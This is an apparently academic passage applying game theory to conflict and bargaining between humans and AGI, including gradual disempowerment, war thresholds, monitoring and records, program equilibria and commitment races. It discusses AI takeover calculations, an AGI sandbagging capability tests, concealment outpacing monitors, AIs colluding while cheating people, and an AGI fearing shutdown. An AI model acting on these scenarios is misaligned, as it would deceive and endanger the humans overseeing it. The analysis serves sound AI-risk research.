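Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose control even if no AI tried to seize it. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This dependence gives people influence beyond their votes and legal rights. As AIs take over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human needs. The losses can reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to influence governments, which then have fewer human taxpayers to answer to.

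In the baseline game, this would look like peace because neither side attacks, but the human payoff would fall year after year. The danger also grows with the number of competitors. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose to a faster one that does not, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. A single dominant AI would not face this competitive pressure, so the outcome would depend more on its goals.

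One objection is that people can have influence without being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many governments spend heavily on them. But pensioners vote, and their states still depend on their children's work. People could also live on income from shares in AI companies, but many people own very little, and shares would protect their owners only while the state enforced property rights.

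Another objection is that loyal AI assistants could warn people about what was happening and help them resist it. This would help if the main problem were ignorance. It would do less about competition, because a company director who gets accurate warnings from an assistant may still replace staff to keep up with a rival. But AIs might also help competitors agree on limits that none would adopt alone.

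The slow pace could also be an advantage, since people would have time to change the law while they still had influence. But they would have to act before the harm was obvious, and their bargaining power would shrink while they argued. The sudden job losses in Imas and colleagues' model also suggest that some stages would be fast.

Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure contracts and property even though they can't vote. Governments rarely tax them into ruin, because that would end a trade that benefits both sides. Humans could be in a similar position in an economy run by AIs. Their property would then be safe only as long as the AIs gained from trading with them.

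### How much humans could hold out for

If human labor becomes worthless to an AI, L is zero and the condition for peace becomes M ≤ C. An AI that does not care about people will then leave them no more than it would cost to remove them.

Salib and Goldstein give an example in which each side has a 50% chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of all resources. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer a settlement that gives humans between 40% and 60%. More generally, if the AI wins with probability p and war destroys a fraction d of the resources, the largest share it would concede is

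1 − p(1 − d)

| AI's chance of winning | Resources destroyed | Most that humans could get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 99% | 20% | 20.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Greater capability lowers this share in two ways, because a stronger AI is more likely to win and can win with less damage.

A tiny share of a much larger economy might still be enough for people. If AIs made the economy 500 times larger, 0.2% of it would equal today's entire economy. But people would first have to survive the early years of that growth. Housing eight billion people at the density of Bangladesh would take about 4% of the world's land, and feeding them would take far more. An AI that wanted to expand quickly would also value resources most in those years, because it could reinvest them. An AI that cared even slightly about people might leave them more than it had to, since what it gave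 up would soon be small compared with its wealth.

Having several AIs could raise the limit on how much humans can keep without being attacked. Suppose ten AIs would share equally whatever was taken from humans, but the one that attacked would bear all the losses from attacking, C. It would attack only if a tenth of the human share was worth more than C, so humans could keep up to 10C. This protection disappears if the AIs share those losses or are copies with the same goals. If the attacker could keep everything it seized, each AI would also have a reason to strike before the others did.

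Humans could also make war less worthwhile for AIs. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs tried to take over. People could manage without these chips more easily than AIs could. If the system would destroy 30% of what an AI hoped to gain, even an AI with a 99.9% chance of winning would do better to concede up to 30% of those gains than to fight. The system would have to survive a surprise attack and never go off by accident, and it would stop deterring AIs once they could make chips beyond its reach.

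## Whether repeated dealings sustain cooperation in large populations

In Salib and Goldstein's proposal, courts enforce the small deals between the two sides. Without a court, a side may still keep a deal because cheating would lose it future deals. Suppose the same two parties deal in every round, and each stays honest until the other cheats, then cheats forever. If honesty earns 3 per round, and cheating earns 5 once and 1 per round after that, honesty is at least as good whenever the discount factor γ is 0.5 or more.

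Folk theorems generalise this result. If players are patient enough (γ close enough to 1), they can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit it to by punishing it. These outcomes include full cooperation but also many worse ones, so the theorems show only that cooperation is possible. The game must also have no known end. If both players know that round 100 is the last, each will cheat in it. Neither then has anything to lose by cheating in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

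A decisive first strike removes the threat of punishment, because the victim cannot respond. If peace is worth 3000 per round and a victor collects 5000 per round forever, an AGI that cares more about the future has more to gain by attacking, much like Saklakov's far-sighted AGI. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) cites two earlier papers with a similar result for games that can enter a state the players cannot leave. Repetition can therefore restrain cheating on trades or overuse of a shared resource, but not an attack that ends the game.

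### How numbers and errors affect cooperation

Suppose each of N players has one unit per round, which it can keep or contribute to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor r, and all N players share it equally. If r is above 1 but below N, everyone does better when all contribute than when none do, but each player gains 1 − r/N by keeping its unit. The players agree to contribute until anyone defects, after which nobody contributes again.

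A player that contributes gets r per round. One that defects gets 1 + r(N − 1)/N once and 1 per round afterwards. Contributing is at least as good if

γ ≥ (N − r) / (r(N − 1))

When r is 2, the patience needed to sustain cooperation is 0.25 for three players, 0.44 for ten and 0.495 for a hundred. It never goes above 0.5, however many players there are. Adding players therefore does little by itself to undermine cooperation. A single defection ends cooperation for everyone, so each player knows that its own choice matters.

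Errors make cooperation harder to sustain in a large group. Suppose the group misreads each player's action with probability 0.01. If a hundred players all contribute, the chance that none is misread in a given round is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If a single misreading ends cooperation, it would last less than two rounds on average.

| Players | Patience needed without errors | Chance of a round without a false alarm | Patience needed with 1% errors |
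|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.37 | none suffices |

With a hundred players, cooperation is so likely to collapse by accident that a player who defects gives up little future cooperation. Under this rule, players cannot sustain cooperation once there are 70 or more of them, however patient they are.

The problem comes mostly from punishing everyone for one report. Suppose instead that the group fines only the player it believes has defected. With a hundred players, defecting gains a player 0.98 and raises its chance of a fine from 1% to 99%, so a fine of 1 is just enough to deter it. Honest players each lose 0.01 per round on average to mistaken fines, and the fine needed barely changes if the group grows to a million. But someone has to collect the fines, and a player that refuses to pay must face a worse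 penalty, such as exclusion from the pool.

### How much information a large group needs

The philosopher David Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand people could not. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) quotes him but notes that large groups often do cooperate. A Canadian maple syrup cartel, for example, monitors the sales of more than 7,000 producers and can fine those who break its rules, impound their syrup and eventually seize their farms. Its members comply because they fear these penalties, not because they fear that one cheat will bring down the whole cartel.

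Sugaya and Wolitzky ask how group size, patience and information trade off when each player sometimes slips by accident, independently of the others. They measure information by C, the most that the public signal can reveal per round about what the players did. Cooperation is impossible if

(1 − γ)N / C

is large. Players then do roughly what they would do in a one-shot game. If nobody ever slipped, one bit per round ("everyone contributed" or "someone did not") could support cooperation in a group of any size. Once players slip, the number of bits needed grows in proportion to the group.

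They also prove a near-converse for random audits, in which the group observes each player's result with probability C/N. A folk theorem holds if the ratio above, multiplied by the logarithm of N, approaches zero. So the amount of information sufficient for cooperation is only slightly larger than the amount necessary.

In a simpler version of the public-goods game, without slips, r is 2 and the group audits ten random players per round, permanently excluding anyone it catches defecting. With a hundred players, each needs a patience of 0.91 to sustain cooperation. With 10,000 players, each needs 0.999, because each is a hundred times less likely to be audited. If the group audits a thousand of the 10,000, the required patience returns to 0.91.

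Collective punishment is much less effective. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that it cannot sustain cooperation in a large group unless 1/(1 − γ) is exponentially large in the number of players. To avoid false alarms, a group could punish everyone only when the number of bad results passes a threshold, but accidents would constantly trigger a low threshold. With a high one, a single player's defection would almost never determine whether punishment occurs, so the threat would give that player little reason to contribute.

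*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) reaches a related conclusion using differential privacy, a standard from research on protecting personal data. A signal meets the standard if changing one player's action hardly changes the probability of anything that others might observe. Signals often meet it in large groups that see only a noisy total, such as a market price. When they do, for a fixed level of patience, every equilibrium of the repeated game consists of near-equilibria of the one-shot game in every round.

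The theorem holds because a player will give up a gain today only if doing so noticeably improves its future. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and one player's action changes the probability of any signal by at most 0.1%. If γ is 0.9, a player will then sacrifice at most about 0.009 per round. If γ is 0.999, the limit is about 1, which is the whole range of payoffs, so it rules out almost nothing. Cooperation can therefore fail in large groups with a given level of patience, but very patient players can sustain it, as can any group with a record of what each member did. But hiding individual actions to protect privacy would make defectors harder to punish.

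### Records, bad apples and new identities

Even a detailed record may not sustain cooperation if players can erase parts of their own. In Pei's model, players meet a new partner each round and can erase the signal their latest action produced. The partner sees what remains in the record, but not how many rounds the player has played. Since a player can always keep its current record by erasing the new signal, its prospects never get worse. It therefore cooperates only when cooperating would clearly improve its record, which can happen only a limited number of times.

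If players stay in the game long enough, nearly all of them either reach a point where their record can't improve or rarely cooperate to begin with. Players then almost never cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, however patient they are. This result still holds if players must pay a small amount to erase entries from their records, as when a restaurant bribes a customer who left a bad review.

Players with medium lifespans may do better. Pei describes an equilibrium in which "seniors", who have cooperated at least once, defect against everyone, while "juniors" cooperate with seniors. A junior accepts this because it will soon be a senior itself. If players live too long, seniors outnumber juniors and becoming a senior is no longer worthwhile. This equilibrium also requires that a player gives up less by cooperating when its partner defects. An AGI that never ages would be in the worst position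 to cooperate, unless something stopped it from erasing the record of its past.

A few players who never cooperate can also do disproportionate damage to cooperation. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky 2020), some players always take the same action, and nobody knows exactly how many there are. If partners are random and anonymous, cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is then impossible. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky 2022) lets players recognise each other, so they can reward or punish individuals. In a large population where some never contribute, penalties for non-contributors can sustain a voluntary public good, but payments to contributors still cannot. An identity system is therefore of limited use if nobody can punish the players it identifies.

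*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) also includes a small share of players with fixed habits. Each player sees a few of its partner's past actions before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation survives or fails depending on whether a player gains more by defecting against a partner who cooperates or against one who defects. If it gains more against a partner who cooperates, always defecting is the only equilibrium that remains. Players are then most tempted to defect against partners with good records, so they no longer punish partners with bad ones.

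Salib and Goldstein's small deals don't meet this condition. Cheating an honest partner raises a player's payoff by 2, from 3 to 5, while cheating a cheat raises it by only 1, from 0 to 1. If the victim of a cheat lost 2 instead of gaining nothing, cheating a cheat would raise the payoff by 3, and cooperation could survive as long as players saw at least two of a partner's past actions. They would trust a partner with no recorded cheating, cheat one with two or more recorded instances, and sometimes cheat one with a single instance. Larger losses for the victim can thus make cooperation easier to sustain.

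Better records of past behavior also help sustain cooperation. Heller and Mohlin show that cooperation can survive in every prisoner's dilemma if each player's visible record covers only how it treated partners who cooperated. This record leaves out retaliation against cheaters, so players can punish them without damaging their reputation.

### Cooperation across a network

*A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) has a more hopeful result for any number of players. Each player sees only what its neighbours in a network do, and can send free messages only to them. A folk theorem holds if and only if the network stays connected when any one player is removed. A ring meets this condition, but a star, in which everyone communicates through one hub, does not, because the hub could block or falsify every report.

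When a player defects, its neighbours report its name and the round. Others pass the report on, with random numbers attached that help expose false messages. Once everyone knows who defected, they punish that player and later reward those who carried out the punishment.

This is consistent with the results about noise, because Benso assumes that players see their neighbours' actions perfectly, whereas the impossibility results depend on errors. His theorem also requires the players' patience to be close to 1. His strategy deals only with players who deviate one at a time, so the theorem doesn't cover a group of copies that defect together and vouch for each other.

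Reporting also takes time. If the longest loop in the network has n players, the protocol sets aside (n − 3)(2n − 3) rounds to spread the news. That is 119 rounds for a ring of ten players and 19,109 for a ring of a hundred. The larger ring would need about 52 years at one round per day, or a little over five hours at one round per second.

### Which of these conditions AI systems could meet

AI systems could communicate that fast, and speed might also help them by letting them play more often, so that they discount less between rounds. An AGI that discounts the future by 5% a year has a γ of 0.95 if it plays one round a year, but about 0.99986 if it plays one a day. In the audit example, ten audits a year could support cooperation among about 190 players who each play one round a year. With daily rounds and ten audits a day, the limit rises to about 71,000. But if the group carries out only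 ten audits a year, daily rounds raise the limit to just 200 or so. Almost all the benefit comes from checking more often, so fast AIs would gain little if only slow humans could check them. Sugaya and Wolitzky also mention an earlier theorem in which very frequent moves make collusion impossible when the signals are noisy, because players learn so little in each moment.

Logs could provide much of the information that these theorems require. Software already records many actions automatically, and if the entries were numbered and cryptographically linked, anyone checking the log could detect missing ones. This would block the kind of erasure in Pei's model. But entries could still be false, and an AGI that controlled the computer doing the recording could act without leaving an entry. Other parties would therefore need to hold the logs or observe the actions directly.

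A superintelligence could check far more records than people could, but it could also disguise a harmful action as a harmless one. If concealment improved faster than monitoring, the error rate would rise as systems became more capable. This would be harder for humans to handle than for AIs, because humans might no longer understand the logs. AIs could then keep cooperating with each other while cheating people undetected.

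Identity is probably the hardest condition to meet. A system can easily copy itself, and one with a record of cheating could return under a new name. In the small deals, a system gains 2 more by cheating an honest partner than by being honest. If others trust newcomers at once and a new identity costs less than 2, a system does best by cheating in every round and then changing its name. A registration fee or deposit above 2 would make this unprofitable, but would also keep out honest newcomers who could not afford it. The group would also have to charge copies with the same goals jointly, like the twins in *How to Count AIs*.

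### Which strategies spread

So far, each player has chosen the best strategy for itself. Strategies could also spread because developers copy the ones that earn the most. *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2016) studies this process in the same kind of public-goods game, and distinguishes the size of the population from the number of members who play together in each game.

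Cooperation is harder to sustain in games with more players. With r at 2, a player gains 0.33 by defecting in a three-player game and 0.98 in a 100-player game, and defectors are also harder to punish in larger games. A larger population makes cooperation easier to sustain. For a game of any size, some cooperative strategies can resist every invader if the population is large enough. When the whole population plays in a single game, the prospects for cooperation are poor.

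Memory helps sustain cooperation in small games because players can punish rare defections they would otherwise forget. Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations of ten with r = 1.2. When players met in pairs, longer memories evolved, cooperators displaced defectors, and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played together, memories grew to only two rounds over 50,000 generations, and defectors remained more common than cooperators.

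A million AIs that mostly deal in pairs could therefore cooperate more easily than a hundred that all depend on one shared resource. More capable systems would presumably remember more, which would help them cooperate in pairs but help much less with a shared resource. However, the simulations draw new strategies at random, while developers and AIs would design theirs. A designer might find one of the few strategies that exploit a cooperative population before that population finds a defence.

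Competition for partners might change what AGIs want as well as how they behave. Suppose many AGIs offer the same service, and each keeps part of what it produces to spend on its own goals. Customers will prefer those that keep less. If competition is strong enough, the argument goes, the AGIs that survive will be those that have given up their own goals to be useful to others.

A small disadvantage in growth could add up. Suppose half of all computing power belongs to AGIs that give everything to their partners and grow by 10% per period, and the other half belongs to AGIs that spend some on themselves and grow by 8%. The second group's share would fall from 50% to about 14% after 100 periods and to about 2.5% after 200. Faster systems might get through those periods sooner.

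But an AGI that cares about its goals would have good reason to hide them while it built up resources, and customers might be unable to detect them. Selection against such goals would also stop once one AGI no longer needed partners. And if the most valuable customers were other AIs, competition would favour what was useful to them, which might not be useful to people. The argument works best for a world where many AGIs have similar strength, their goals are open to inspection and their customers are mostly human.

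### A race that ends when someone wins

States racing to build AGI also deal with each other repeatedly. Root (2026), in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a race between the United States and China. In the one-shot version, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but each side's dominant strategy leads to mutual sabotage. Root then adds possible AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes cumulative risks to both sides, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

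It is surprising that repetition makes things worse, because it usually helps sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), an earlier RAND paper, shows how a race can weaken this effect. In its model, two countries choose in each round between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. With probability 1 − p, one of them develops AGI in that round and the race ends. The winner gets A and the other gets B. If either has accelerated, both also lose c, which represents the greater danger of catastrophe.

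Let G be the expected gain from being more likely to win if only one country accelerates. In a single round, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if G is larger than c. In the repeated version, each country earns C per round while both keep to the baseline and D if both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone earns F. If one acceleration leads both to accelerate from then on, restraint is an equilibrium when

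c + (C − D)p / (1 − p) > (1 − p)G + p(F − D)

Suppose A is 100 and B is 20, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, so G is 20. If c is 10, C is 3, D is 2 and F is 4, restraint holds when the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below 50%. If A is instead 1000 because a breakthrough would bring decisive weapons, that chance must be below about 8%. But if A is 100 and c is above 20, restraint is an equilibrium even in a single round, which fits Root's finding that shared dangers can make cooperation possible.

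Both RAND models have only two countries. If each developer had an independent 10% chance of reaching AGI per round, the chance that at least one would reach it in a given round would be 19% with two developers and 52% with seven. With the payoffs unchanged, a 52% chance would be enough to end restraint in the example. Each country would also have more rivals to watch, and Abraham and colleagues stress that punishment works only if countries can detect who has broken the agreement.

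They also assume that the chance of AGI arriving stays the same from round to round. If it rises as research progresses, restraint may last for years and then fail shortly before AGI arrives, when it matters most. Countries that expected this would have less reason to hold back earlier.

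## Whether more capable systems can bargain and keep agreements

Repeated dealings cannot restrain a side that expects one attack to settle everything. But even that side may prefer a settlement, such as one between 40% and 60% in Salib and Goldstein's example, because war is destructive. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why rational leaders ever fight when some peaceful division would leave both sides better off.

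In his example, two sides are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning everything. War is therefore worth $30 to each side, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. More generally, suppose side A wins with probability p, and the war costs the two sides c_A and c_B as fractions of the prize. Both then prefer peace if A's share is between

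p − c_A and p + c_B

The bargaining range exists even when the sides are very unequal. The games with one AGI mostly leave bargaining out, because each side can attack or refrain but cannot make an offer.

Fearon thinks rational states miss such bargains mainly because they have private information that they would rather misrepresent, or because they cannot commit to keeping the bargain. He finds a third explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided, less convincing. Two states could, for example, draw lots for sole control of an AI project. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats indivisible prizes as another commitment problem, since the loser of a draw might refuse to accept the result.

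### When one side knows more

If both sides in the $100 example are certain they will win, each values war at $80 and no split satisfies both. Fearon argues that rational players with the same information should agree about the odds, so a disagreement like this requires private information. The sides could share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, and sometimes by hiding it.

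He illustrates this with the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance if it attacked at once. If Japan had announced that its army was better than the Russians thought, they would have had no reason to believe it. Explaining its plans might have persuaded them, but would have made the plans less likely to work.

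Suppose humanity makes a single offer to an AGI whose chance of winning a war is either 30% or 70%, and only the AGI knows which. Fighting would lose each side 0.1 of the prize. The weaker AGI would accept a share of 0.2, while the stronger would need 0.6. Offering 0.6 guarantees peace and leaves humanity with 0.4. Offering 0.2 leaves humanity with 0.8 if the AGI is weak, but leads to a war worth 0.2 to humanity if the AGI is strong. If the two types are equally likely, the low offer is worth 0.5 on average. Humanity therefore does better on average by making the low offer, even though it carries a 50% risk of war.

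A mediator might not help. To guarantee peace, a settlement would have to give both types of AGI the same share, at least 0.6, because a weak AGI could otherwise claim to be strong. But if the AGI has only a 25% chance of being the strong type, humanity expects 0.5 from war and would refuse the remaining 0.4. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) explains that uncertainty about the balance of power can prevent every bargaining procedure from guaranteeing peace. Uncertainty about how much the other side minds fighting is less serious. If both sides know the odds and neither gains by striking first, each would rather accept a share equal to its chance of winning than fight.

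### When one side is becoming stronger

Even two sides that know everything about each other may fight if one of them is gaining power. Suppose humanity and an AGI divide a prize of 1 in each of two periods, and a war in the first period gives the winner both prizes. The AGI's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and p₂ in the second. A war reduces humanity's payoff by c_H and the AGI's by c_A.

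By attacking at once, humanity expects 2(1 − p₁) − c_H. If it waits, the most it can get is the whole of the first prize and whatever the AGI leaves of the second. The AGI will not accept less than p₂ − c_A in the second period, since it could get that much by fighting. Humanity therefore attacks if

p₂ − 2p₁ > c_H + c_A

If the AGI's chance of winning rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and war costs each side 0.1, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2. Humanity expects 1.5 from attacking and at most 1.3 from waiting, so it attacks. The AGI expects 0.3 from this war. Both would do better under a deal that gave humanity 1.6 and the AGI 0.4 over the two periods, but the AGI cannot credibly promise to keep it, because it could demand 0.7 in the second period alone.

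If the AGI's chance of winning rose only to 0.5, the left side would be 0.1 and humanity could do better by waiting. Powell's version, which has no final period, shows how the danger depends on the destructiveness of war. If war destroys a fraction d of all future benefits and the players are very patient, a single jump in one side's chance of winning leads to war when it is larger than

d / (1 − d)

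The jump must be more than 25 percentage points if war destroys 20% of the benefits, but just over one point is enough if war destroys only 1%. Rapid gains in capability could therefore increase the danger in two ways, by making the jumps larger and by letting an attacker win with less damage.

Powell shows that an advantage from striking first causes a similar problem, because a side that negotiates gives its opponent the chance to strike. If whoever attacks first in Fearon's $100 example wins 75% of the time, attacking is worth $55 to either side after the $20 cost of fighting, and no split gives both sides that much. If the first attacker wins 65% of the time, attacking is worth only $45, so an equal split is stable. If an AGI can disable its rivals before they have a defence, there might therefore be no agreement that both sides would keep.

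A concession can also change the balance of power. Suppose humans and an AGI are dividing the world's computing power, and the AGI's chance of winning a war is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share. War again reduces each side's expected payoff by 0.1. With a tenth of the computing power, the AGI expects 0.44 from war and humans expect 0.36. If the odds stayed the same, both sides would prefer any AGI share between 0.44 and 0.64 to war. But more computing power also improves the AGI's odds, so it would gain from attacking until it had two thirds. That would leave humans with one third, which is less than they expect from war now, so they would fight rather than concede it.

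This follows an example by Baliga and Sjöström, who call the problem Ethelred's trap, after an English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, only to have them return for more. Baliga and Sjöström show that instalments can avoid war if the stronger side can at least promise not to attack before the next one arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, and a war in which each side loses a tenth of one period's benefits, the AGI's share would rise to about 64% after ten instalments and 82% eventually, so humans would avoid war only by giving up most of what they have. Instalments may still fail if, at some threshold, slightly more computing power makes the AGI much stronger.

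### Why an AGI may be a difficult partner

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applies this theory to AGI and argues that failures of information and commitment are especially likely between AIs and humans. He also co-wrote the baseline game.

Goldstein argues that AI capabilities are hard to measure. A score on a multiple-choice test is little guide to the chance of winning a war. There is also no record of past wars between humans and AIs, and such a war might involve unfamiliar weapons and decisions at inhuman speed. These difficulties matter only if the two sides judge the odds differently. Goldstein expects them to, because they will analyse evidence differently, and he thinks human leaders who see AIs as tools may assume that humans cannot lose. Overconfidence on one side is enough to cause war. In the $100 example, if humanity is certain of victory it demands $80,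 while an AGI that correctly puts the odds at 50% needs $30, so no division of the $100 satisfies both.

He expects power to shift quickly as developers train systems with more data and computing, as new abilities appear suddenly, and as AIs help to improve AI. Agreements on two of the most likely subjects of negotiation would also shift power, because winning the right to improve itself would make an AGI stronger and accepting an off switch would make it weaker.

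Goldstein also worries that humans and AGIs would struggle to keep a war limited. Human enemies often rely on focal points, obvious stopping places such as a border or a ban on nuclear weapons. He models the choice as a stag hunt. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one escalates, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore limits its attacks only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. States can expect each other to spare civilians because each has civilians to lose. An AGI may have none, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

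His remedies include better tests of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and perhaps a territory for AIs, such as Antarctica. Better tests seem the least risky, although an AGI might deliberately do badly on them. Limits on growth address shifting power directly, but rival developers would first have to agree on them, and each could gain by breaking the agreement. Territory could provide a clear border but would also give AIs resources to fight with.

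### Whether superintelligence would help

Goldstein restricts his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. He thinks models of strategic conflict stop applying when one side is vastly stronger, as when people step on anthills. Humans and a superintelligence might well agree about who would win, and neither would have a further shift in power to fear. That would remove two causes of war, but only because humans had so little left to bargain with. The superintelligence could also break any agreement unless something outside its control enforced it.

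Two superintelligences of similar strength would have more to gain from solving these problems. They might estimate the odds more accurately and make fewer reasoning errors. But intelligence alone would not remove their reasons for secrecy. Each might know of an attack that would work only if the other did not know about it, as Japan did in 1904. They would also have to inspect each other without revealing every weakness, perhaps by letting a sealed program examine both and report only the odds.

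Commitment might be easier, because software can let each side make its choice depend on how the other will choose. In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then acts. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, for any number of players.

Suppose both players in the baseline game submit a program that refrains from attacking if the other program is identical and attacks otherwise. Each gets 3000. A player that submits anything else is attacked and gets at most 1000, so neither has a reason to change. Peace is therefore an equilibrium, even though the game is played only once and attacking is the dominant strategy in the original version.

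This program is fragile because one extra space in the other program's code is enough to start a war. A more flexible program refrains from attacking with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. With ε at 0.01, two such programs simulate each other to a depth of about 100 on average before one simulation refrains and all the others copy it. A program that always attacks can expect about 1040 against this one, compared with 3000 for keeping the peace.

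Another type of program refrains if it can prove that its opponent will refrain. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the proving and simulating types can cooperate. This is encouraging for AIs from different developers, who would be unlikely to write identical programs.

Simulation becomes much harder with more players. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains, a program with two opponents would have to simulate both, and each simulation could start two more. If ε, the chance that a program refrains without simulating, is 0.01, each simulation starts 1.98 others on average, so there would be more than 900 at the tenth level. To keep the number from growing with each level, ε would have to be at least 0.5 with three players and about 0.89 with ten. The programs would then refrain without checking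 so often that attackers would have little to fear. A shared source of random numbers could help by making every simulation stop at the same depth, so that identical simulations need to run only once.

The same paper describes a folk theorem for programs, which Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004. As in repeated games, programs can support bad outcomes as well as good ones. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that pure Nash equilibria of the original game remain equilibria when players use programs, so two programs that always attack are still an equilibrium in the baseline game. Readable code makes peace possible, but the players must still choose compatible programs.

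### The danger of committing first

The ability to make commitments can also cause war. A player that irrevocably demands most of the prize leaves the other to either accept the rest or fight. Both may therefore rush to commit first, which researchers call a commitment race.

Baliga and Sjöström describe a model of this problem. Suppose two AIs each hold half of a prize worth 1, have even odds in a war and would each lose 0.2 by fighting. If only one commits to a demand it cannot withdraw, it can demand 0.7, because the other expects just 0.3 from war. Suppose also that an attempt to commit succeeds 80% of the time. If the other AI does not try to commit, an AI gets 0.66 on average by trying and 0.5 by holding back. If the other does try, it gets 0.37 by trying and 0.34 by holding back. Both therefore try if an attempt reduces their payoff by less than about 0.03. There is then a 64% chance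 that both attempts succeed and the AIs go to war, because neither can withdraw its demand.

If better technology made attempts to commit succeed 95% of the time, the chance of war would rise to 90%, provided that players gave up almost nothing by trying. If attempts always succeeded, a player would gain nothing by committing once the other side had committed, and the game would become chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way. Making war more destructive might not prevent such races to commit. It can make war more likely in a version of the game where players do not know how much the other gives up to commit, because a committed player can demand more.

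More players add to the danger. If each player's attempt succeeds 10% of the time and any two demands are incompatible, the chance of a clash is 1% with two players but 26% with ten.

Commitments can be more flexible. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an online post from 2026, two AIs commit to programs instead of fixed demands. In its example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise it demands at least half and fights if Bob's program refuses. Two such programs could settle on equal shares, and neither would have to give in merely because the other committed first.

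Before choosing a program, each AI can make partial commitments, such as handing later decisions to a successor with known values. It can also gather information, improve its ability to commit, or refuse to learn what the other has done. Refusing makes sense for one AI, Alice, if the other, Bob, would make an aggressive commitment only because he expected her to see it and give way. But Bob can refuse too, and both may then commit to incompatible demands. In this model, the AIs need not reach a Nash equilibrium, so their expectations about each other can be wrong.

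A reader's comment on the post proposes a milder penalty for clashing demands. If both AIs insist on 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own final share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%, which is far better than a war that might destroy everything, and the penalty still discourages excessive demands.

The post's author considers "safe Pareto improvements" among the most promising ways to prevent AI conflict. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave each at least as well off as before, whatever demands they would have made. In the $100 example, the two sides could agree to replace any war with a coin toss. If their demands clashed, each would then expect $50 instead of $30.

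If failed negotiations do less damage, both sides might demand more. The agents that negotiate for them must therefore bargain as though failure would still lead to a real war. Developers might achieve this by giving an AI a "surrogate goal", something it treats as valuable so that opponents threaten that instead of what its owner cares about. An opponent could then carry out its threat without doing real harm. This works only if the AI gives in to threats no more often than before and its opponent can verify that the new goal is genuine.

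### Who can verify whom

The post starts from the idea that advanced AIs may be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. An AI could let others inspect its code or train a successor to keep a promise. People cannot let others inspect their minds, and one government cannot fully bind the next. But people cannot yet tell from a large model's weights whether it will keep an agreement.

How much this matters depends on how reliable inspection has to be. Suppose an inspector detects a planned attack with probability v and fights back when it does. With the baseline payoffs, an attacker expects 5000 − 4000v, compared with 3000 from peace, so inspection deters it only if v is above 0.5. If another AI would detect the plan 90% of the time and humans only 30% of the time, the attacker expects 1400 from attacking the AI and 3800 from attacking humans, so it would keep the peace with the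 AI but attack humans.

Humans may also attack because they cannot verify an AGI's promises. In the two-period example, if an AGI could prove that it would take only 0.4 over both periods, humanity would get 1.6 and have no reason to fight. Another AI that could check this promise would accept the deal, but humans who could not check it would attack even if the AGI meant to keep its word.

But the example also shows that an agreement can hold when only one side's commitments can be verified. Humanity would not need to bind itself, because it would gain more by keeping this agreement than by attacking. Tools that let people check an AI's commitments could therefore prevent some wars even if AIs never learned to read human intentions. These tools would not help an AGI that feared humans would shut it down after it gave up its means of defence, because that AGI would need a commitment from humans.

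Human institutions can provide some commitments of this kind. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes legal contracts as conditional commitments, in which each party promises to honour the contract if the other does. This resembles the program that refrains only when its opponent does, except that a court enforces the promise. Court enforcement works for small deals but not for a promise to keep the peace. Humans could also ask one AI to verify another, but they would have to trust the inspector, which might share the other AI's flaws or benefit from its attack.

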